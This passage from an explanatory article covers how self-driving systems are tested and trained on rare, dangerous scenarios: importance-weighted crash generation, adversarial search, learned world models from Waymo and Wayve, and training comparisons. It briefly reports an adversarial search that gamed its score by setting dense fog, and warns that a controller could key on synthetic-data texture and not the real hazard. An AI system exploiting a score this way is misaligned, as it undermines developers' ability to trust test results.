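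Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because harmless moments add noise to the gradient, as Liu and Feng's variance theorem describes. At each step, Feng and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash within a short time, such as a second, erring on the high side. They delete the steps with no appreciable danger and connect the rest. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into the tested car's path. The method skipped the 28 steps between these two moves, so the first move directly received its share of the credit for the crash.

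When the only reward was 20 points for a crash, the method deleted 99.3% of steps and 80.5% of entire runs. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

Feng and colleagues changed the reward to estimate how often the car would crash in natural traffic, because causing as many crashes as possible does not measure that rate. Each crash carries a penalty equal to the product of two importance weights, one for the traffic policy under training and one for a fixed policy that collects the data. A crash has a large weight if natural traffic would produce it much more often than the trained traffic does. Training reduces the penalty by making such crashes more frequent, which also makes the final estimate less noisy.

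The table shows how many tests the method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
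| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. Those ratios depend on a calculated comparison, because nobody drove 25 million track tests in natural traffic.

In the 400 m case, natural sampling needs (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes to reach the required precision. At the natural crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, that takes 190 million tests. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often but reduced the number of tests by a factor of only 2,100, to 91,000. Those tests would contain about 290 crashes, nearly ten times as many as natural sampling needs, because crashes with unequal weights give a less precise estimate than the same number of natural ones.

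Like other importance-weighted estimates, this one depends on an accurate model of natural traffic and leaves out crashes that the simulator never produces. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the road layout, and left weather and other conditions for later work. They suggest that the near misses could also help train the tested car, but they did not try this. Their results therefore show that the method speeds up testing, not that it makes a car safer.

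### Adversarial search

A simpler search needs only a simulator, a controller, a list of adjustable conditions and a score for how badly each run goes. It repeatedly changes the conditions and reruns the simulation, moving towards conditions that produce worse runs.

If the fault that makes the braking controller wrongly continue at 20.3 m is 30 cm wide, a random distance between 0 and 200 m has a 0.15% chance of falling inside it, so a random search would need about 670 simulations on average. If the braking score starts to dip 3 m away on either side, a search that moves toward lower scores will find the fault from about 3% of starting points. At five simulations per attempt, this search would need about 170 simulations on average. If the score does not dip until the last few centimetres, the guided search has no advantage.

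Adversarial searches often return the same weakness many times, and they can also exploit the scoring in ways that teach the developer little. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the search learned to set dense fog, which disabled the car's perception and made it stop in the middle of driving. Stopping in traffic can be dangerous, but developers already know that a car cannot see through thick enough fog. Limiting the fog's density, or penalizing the search for repeating an earlier find, would direct it toward other failures.

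### Learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given the current scene and the car's action. It can be run repeatedly as a simulator, which avoids the need to build one by hand.

Waymo (2026) describes one based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data. This matters for its cars because Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple types of sensor "indispensable". Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

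- **Driving actions.** They can replay a recorded drive and have the car take a different route or yield less readily.
- **Scene layout.** They can move other road users and change the signals or the road itself.
- **Written instructions.** They can change the weather or time of day, or request a completely new scene.

The examples include a tornado, an elephant, a wrong-way vehicle and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic option because the scene comes from actual footage.

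Wayve, a British company, has similar models. *GAIA-2* (2025) generates video from several camera views at once, in British, American and German settings. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its successor GAIA-3 can generate safety-critical variations of a scene, and Wayve says the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. That could mean a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, so the figure doesn't show how much of the generated material is still unusable.

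World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variations for training and testing. Starting from a real scene should keep the variations closer to what the robot will encounter, but limits them to the kinds of task that someone has already set up.

Simulating a hazard does not show that a car can handle it. Waymo published a simulated flood in February 2026, and in April it decided on a recall related to flooded roads (NHTSA, 2026). In its account of the world model, Waymo does not say whether its driving software had trained on simulated floods or whether such training reduced failures. The recall is therefore only weak evidence against training on simulated hazards, and the simulated flood is equally weak evidence for it.

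The Chinese outlet 具身研习社 (2026), in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, makes a broader objection after Waymo's recall over work zones. The column argues that scenes covered in training can combine with new speeds, traffic and temporary signs to cause new failures, so no generator will produce every rare case. It recommends putting more effort into turning each real failure into new training and test cases. This seems sensible, though a world model could also help with that by generating variations on the failure.

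### Impossible cases and cases with no safe response

A generated scene can look convincing but get details wrong that affect driving. For example, a video model can render the surface of flood water realistically without representing its depth. Generated lidar data is harder to check than generated images. Engineers can compare a generated video of an elephant with many real ones, but Waymo probably has few if any lidar recordings of elephants.

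The controller may also learn to recognise generated data instead of the hazard. If every emergency in training comes from the world model and every ordinary drive comes from real sensors, the controller can use any slight difference in texture to decide when to brake. It would do very well in simulated emergencies but might fail in real ones. Generating ordinary scenes with the same model reduces this risk, because the texture no longer predicts the right action.

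Other road users can behave just as unrealistically in generated cases. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, three cars surrounded the tested car, one cutting in front while two closed in from behind. Human drivers would very rarely do this by chance. Importance weights correct for this rarity in testing, but without them, such a case could influence training far more than its natural frequency warrants.

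Some generated cases have no safe response. In reinforcement learning, a crash the car cannot avoid adds noise to training without favouring any action, and in imitation learning there is no successful action to copy. Developers can filter out these cases by checking whether a planner with full knowledge of the simulation could avoid the crash.

However, a planner with full knowledge of the scenario may use information that the controller can't observe. Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 10 m/s when a child steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead. The car needs 11.25 m to stop, so a collision is unavoidable. The planner is given the child's movements in advance and brakes early, so the filter would keep the case. A controller that copied the planner's braking would have no visible reason to brake except the van.

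This case can still be useful if the simulation starts earlier. At 8 m/s the car's stopping distance is 8²/16 + 8/2 = 8 m, so a driver who had slowed to just under 8 m/s before reaching the van could have stopped. The earlier start shows how fast to pass parked vans, which a test covering only the last second would not show.

### What training comparisons show

To find out whether training on rare cases helps, a developer can train two versions of a controller on data that differs only in whether it includes those cases. The developer then needs to test both versions on rare cases that neither trained on, and on ordinary driving, because a controller that handles emergencies better may also brake needlessly more often.

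Jiang and colleagues found that mining raised the score on large vehicles, the rare class, by 0.15 and barely changed the score on regular vehicles, which was 0.909 instead of 0.910. This is the clearest gain among the studies discussed here, but the network only detects vehicles and does not decide how to respond to them.

Xu and colleagues come closer to testing decisions. Human raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how closely its path matches a highly rated one. Training on the rare segments raised the average model score from 7.14 to 7.22 on a separate set of rare scenes. Images from more cameras added another 0.08, and sampling several answers added 0.09. A model's score cannot fall below 4, so each of these gains is between 1% and 2% of the available range. The comparison does not include ordinary driving.

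The test also measures how closely a predicted path matches a rated one, not whether it would fail. At 11 m/s or more, the predicted path can be off by up to 4 m along the road after three seconds, and 7.2 m after five, without losing marks. A car that stops 3 m too late, past an obstacle instead of just before it, could therefore still score 10. The model's path does not affect what happens next in the scene, so the test would not reveal compounding errors. The models also receive the recorded car's recent movements, which may hint at the right response because the raters chose moments when the car had already begun to react.

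In *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Li, Li and Chen (2026) improved a safety predictor by removing some of its training data. The predictor is a network used with a simulated robot whose shield automatically adjusts how conservative it is, and it predicts how dangerous each setting would be. They estimated how much each training example increased the network's error in dangerous situations, removed the worst 10% and retrained the network. Prediction error fell by 35.6%, and the robot had no collisions among 16 obstacles, compared with three before.

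Three collisions in one environment are too few to establish a difference in safety, but the fall in prediction error suggests that bad examples can do considerable harm in dangerous situations. Li and colleagues note that simulation labels are noisy near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, where a developer would also look for informative edge cases. Jiang and colleagues' mislabelled "rare" objects point to the same risk, so the most unusual examples are worth checking before training.

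None of these results rules out worse performance in ordinary driving. In Bayat and colleagues' celebrity-face experiment, average accuracy fell slightly as accuracy on the worst-performing group rose.

A slightly higher failure rate on ordinary drives can cancel a large improvement on rare ones. Suppose a rare situation occurs in one drive in 10,000, and new training data halves the controller's failure rate there from 20% to 10%. This prevents one failure per 100,000 drives. If the failure rate on ordinary drives rises from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the total number of failures stays the same.

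The loss is also much harder to detect than the gain. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of tests for each version is about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 tests of the rare situation per version. The rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million ordinary drives per version. A developer who runs a few thousand of each would see the improvement and probably miss the harm. Simulation with importance weights could reduce the second number, if the simulator can produce the relevant failures.

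### Reasoning as a substitute for rare data

Some researchers expect models with broader general knowledge to need far fewer rare examples. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it, and Liu and Feng note that people usually learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. As one of three possible approaches, they suggest that models trained on large collections of text and images could supply similar knowledge.

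The comparison with people is somewhat misleading, because a learner driver has already spent sixteen years or more finding out how objects and people move. Most of that experience had nothing to do with driving, which supports the proposal in one respect, but it is unclear whether text and video can teach the same things.

Waabi, a Canadian company, claims that its system already learns from few examples and carries over what it learns between trucks and cars. In Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026), its founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that neither hand-written rules nor billions of miles of road data can scale. But Waabi trains the system in a detailed simulator, so it may still rely on rare cases that are simulated instead of recorded. The company's trucks in Texas still have safety drivers, whom it plans to remove next year.

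The public leaderboard for Waymo's rare segments allows a rough comparison of three models that start from a language model and write out their reasoning before choosing a path with three that do not.

| Model | Type | Written reasoning | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poutine | Language model | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Language model | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion | No | 7.72 |
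| AutoVLA | Language model | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | No | 7.54 |

One reasoning model came first, but another came fifth, behind both diffusion models. Poutine also had an advantage because its reinforcement learning used the leaderboard's own score as the reward, while AutoVLA's used distance from the recorded path. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps a model use additional driving data from other sources, but the models differ in too many other ways to confirm this. All three reasoning models also trained on Waymo's rare segments, so their scores are not evidence that reasoning makes such data unnecessary.

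Broad training alone has not made robot arms reliable. The vision-language-action models in the LIBERO tests build on general models of images and text, yet they often reached for an object's old position after someone had moved it. Models that reason in words before acting might do better, but they would take longer to make each decision.

Liu and Feng also raise the problem of hallucination, in which a model gives a confident but false answer. They cite 2023 work by Kandpal and colleagues on how language models struggle to learn rare facts. If that difficulty extends to driving, general models would be least reliable in the unusual scenes where developers most need them.

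Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models that pass their knowledge and reasoning to "student" models small enough to run in the car. A teacher can suggest an action for any scene, which reduces the need for human labels, but someone still has to supply the scenes, including emergencies. Waymo also trains and tests its driving software on simulated collisions and bad weather, and a separate system in the car checks each path the model proposes.
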